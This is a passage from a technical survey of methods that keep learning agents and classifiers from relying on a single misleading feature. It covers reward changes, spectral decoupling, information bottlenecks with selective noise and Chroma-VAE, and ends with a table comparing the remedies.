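In Pong, an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball prevented the agent from depending on one feature. A penalty for unnecessary tool calls nearly eliminated searches on mathematics problems. To design these rewards and penalties, someone had to know what the Pong agent should attend to and when a tool was needed.

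People can also supply this knowledge when a system learns the reward from their preferences. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), people give a reason for each preference, such as the size of a cube, and the method uses it to separate the relevant feature from others that vary with it. The researchers swapped the cubes' colors in the test and report that methods without this separation often failed because they had confused color with size. Separating the features corrects the reward, but a policy could still use a different shortcut to earn it.

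### Limiting confidence with spectral decoupling

Spectral decoupling, the penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues propose in *Gradient Starvation*, changes the optimizer's task instead of the reward. For labels y<sub>i</sub> of −1 or +1 and outputs ŷ<sub>i</sub>, the loss is

$$L = \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i \hat{y}_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat{y}_i^2$$

In their simplified network model, each example then keeps contributing to the gradient by an amount that depends only on λ, regardless of what the network has learned from the other examples.

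Spectral decoupling was also tested on a network that had to recognize blond hair in photographs of faces. Only 0.85% of the training pictures showed blond men, so gender was a misleading cue. A variant of the method, with four settings to tune, raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

These experiments use supervised learning. The four-cue example can show what might happen in reinforcement learning if the penalty λz²/2, with λ = 0.1, is subtracted from the expected reward. A policy that uses only the strong cue then does best by following it 79% of the time instead of always. At 79%, the expected update to each weak cue, including the effect of the penalty, is 0.024, about six times the update for a policy that follows the strong cue 99% of the time.

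A penalty can also be too strong. As λ becomes very large, all the weights shrink, and the strong cue's weight settles at 4.7 times that of each weak cue, so three weak cues together can never overrule it. The policy would use every cue to adjust its action probabilities, but the strong cue would always determine its preferred action. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength using the test conditions in their experiment with colored digits.

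Changing the optimizer may also fail if the misleading feature is almost never wrong in training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in one simple classification problem, such a feature comes to dominate when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. It also notes that a popular remedy, retraining how a network uses the features it has already learned, assumes that those features include the useful ones.

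### Selective noise and the information bottleneck

An information bottleneck limits how much a network's hidden layer can record about its input. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, apply one to PPO. Their network turns each state s into a random code z, from which it chooses an action, and they add this term to the training loss:

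$$\beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p_\theta(z \mid s) \,\Vert\, q(z)\right]$$

Here p<sub>θ</sub>(z | s) is the distribution of codes for state s, and q(z) is a fixed distribution that does not depend on the state. The penalty is zero if the code contains no information about the state. A larger β increases the penalty for each bit of information.

Randomness in the network causes problems in reinforcement learning that it does not cause in supervised learning. It can make the agent take bad actions that end an episode early, and it makes the critic's estimates and the policy updates less reliable. Selective noise injection therefore turns the noise off when the agent collects experience and when the critic estimates values. To update the policy, it combines a gradient computed with noise and one computed without it.

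Igl and colleagues first tested the combination in a gridworld where an agent crosses up to three connected rooms in a random layout. It reached the goal in 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts, while every other method solved less than 3% of two-room layouts and no three-room layouts. In CoinRun, the combination also performed best on new levels after training on 500, while ordinary dropout reduced performance.

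These tests do not show whether the bottleneck prevents agents from relying on a single feature. The coin was in its usual place in the new CoinRun levels, so an agent could still succeed by running right. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a bottleneck helped CartPole agents cope with physical parameters more than ten times larger than in training, but changing how the environment moves does not necessarily make any input misleading.

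### Can a bottleneck increase reliance on one feature?

Limiting information could increase reliance on the strongest feature if that feature also takes the fewest bits to record. In the four-cue example, this depends on where the limit applies. If the network combines the cues before the bottleneck and sends only "left" or "right" through it, the message takes one bit whether the network copies the strong cue or uses the best rule, so the limit gives the strong cue no advantage.

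If each cue has to pass through the bottleneck separately, each uses one bit. The strong cue raises the score from 0.50 to 0.90, while the three weak cues together add only 0.010 and use three more bits. With any penalty between 0.0033 and 0.40 per bit, the best policy uses only the strong cue, although it would use all four without the bottleneck.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in supervised learning. It treats learning as compression and predicts that a learner will move from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature only when the better predictions save more description length than the more complex rule adds. More training data makes this more likely, because the savings grow with the number of predictions while the added length stays the same. Neural networks followed the predicted sequence in a partly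 synthetic test.

The most direct evidence comes from *Chroma-VAE*, in which Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to recognize blond hair and added a small blue patch to 90% of the pictures of blond people. They compared networks with bottlenecks of 4, 32 and 128 hidden units and found that the saliency maps concentrated more on the patch as the bottleneck got smaller.

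Saliency maps do not show how a network uses what they highlight, but a second test supports the result. The researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct the pictures from a classifier's hidden layer. It reproduced the patch sharply, but the faces with a patch looked much alike, so the hidden layer had kept mainly the shortcut. *Chroma-VAE* uses this to prevent reliance on the shortcut, by confining it to a small part of a hidden code and training a new classifier on the rest.

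In a supervised experiment by Igl and colleagues, a bottleneck had the opposite effect. Each example contained two signals that identified its class, and the bottleneck helped the network use the one that still worked in the test. The misleading signal came in many forms, so it took more information to record, whereas in Chroma-VAE it was a simple patch. A bottleneck seems to make the network use whichever feature is more compact, and that may be a shortcut such as the opponent's paddle or a prompt tag. Igl and colleagues acknowledge that compression does not guarantee robustness when the data changes.

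An information bottleneck can be more effective when combined with a requirement that a feature's relation to the answer stay the same across several training environments. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for certain classification problems, adding the bottleneck fixes failures that this requirement alone does not prevent. The training environments still have to differ in a way that exposes the misleading feature.

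Another risk of compressing the agent's behavior is that more repetitive behavior could strengthen the correlations an agent creates through its own routine. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces a method that rewards agents for predictable sequences of states and actions. On a task in which a simulated robot has to stand, with irrelevant inputs added, the method outperformed both SAC and RPC, an earlier method that limits information from the observations. The added inputs were unrelated to the reward, so any correlation was accidental, and the experiment did not test correlations created by the agent's own routine.

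### Comparing the remedies

No remedy covers all three ways a feature can fail without some knowledge of which feature, situation or behavior matters.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What must be known in advance | Cost on ordinary input | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the feature | All three, for that feature | Which feature is misleading | None in Pong; 29% in one version of CartPole | Good in reinforcement learning when the shortcut is known |
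| Hide the feature visibly | Missing | Which inputs could be lost | Small if the other inputs are enough | Good in simulators; mixed in imitation learning |
| Secretly replace the feature with random values | Uninformative; set by someone else only if the policy learns to ignore it | Which feature to replace, and how often | Up to 0.126 in the four-cue example | Arithmetic only |
| Recombine states | Uninformative | A list of separate features | About 2% on average | Eight simulated tasks from one research group |
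| Vary the levels or use minimax regret | Uninformative | How to generate levels where the shortcut fails | None expected in CoinRun, where both rules earn the same on normal levels | Good in games and gridworlds |
| Explore more or train on advantages | Uninformative, if the agent's routine created the correlation | Nothing about the feature | Exploration can waste training time | A few gridworlds, with mixed results for exploration |
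| Change the reward | Uninformative or set by someone else | What the agent should attend to, or when an action is needed | No loss on mathematics; unknown on factual questions | Weak: Pong and single training runs with language models |
| Train against worst-case observations | Set by someone else, within a small limit | How far the input can be altered | From none to 72% | Many experiments, but stronger attacks weakened early results |
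| Spectral decoupling | Uninformative or reversed | How strong to make the penalty | 3 points in the test with faces | Supervised learning only |
| Information bottleneck with selective noise | None shown directly | Whether the intended feature is the more compact one | None seen in CoinRun | Good for new levels; untested for one misleading feature |
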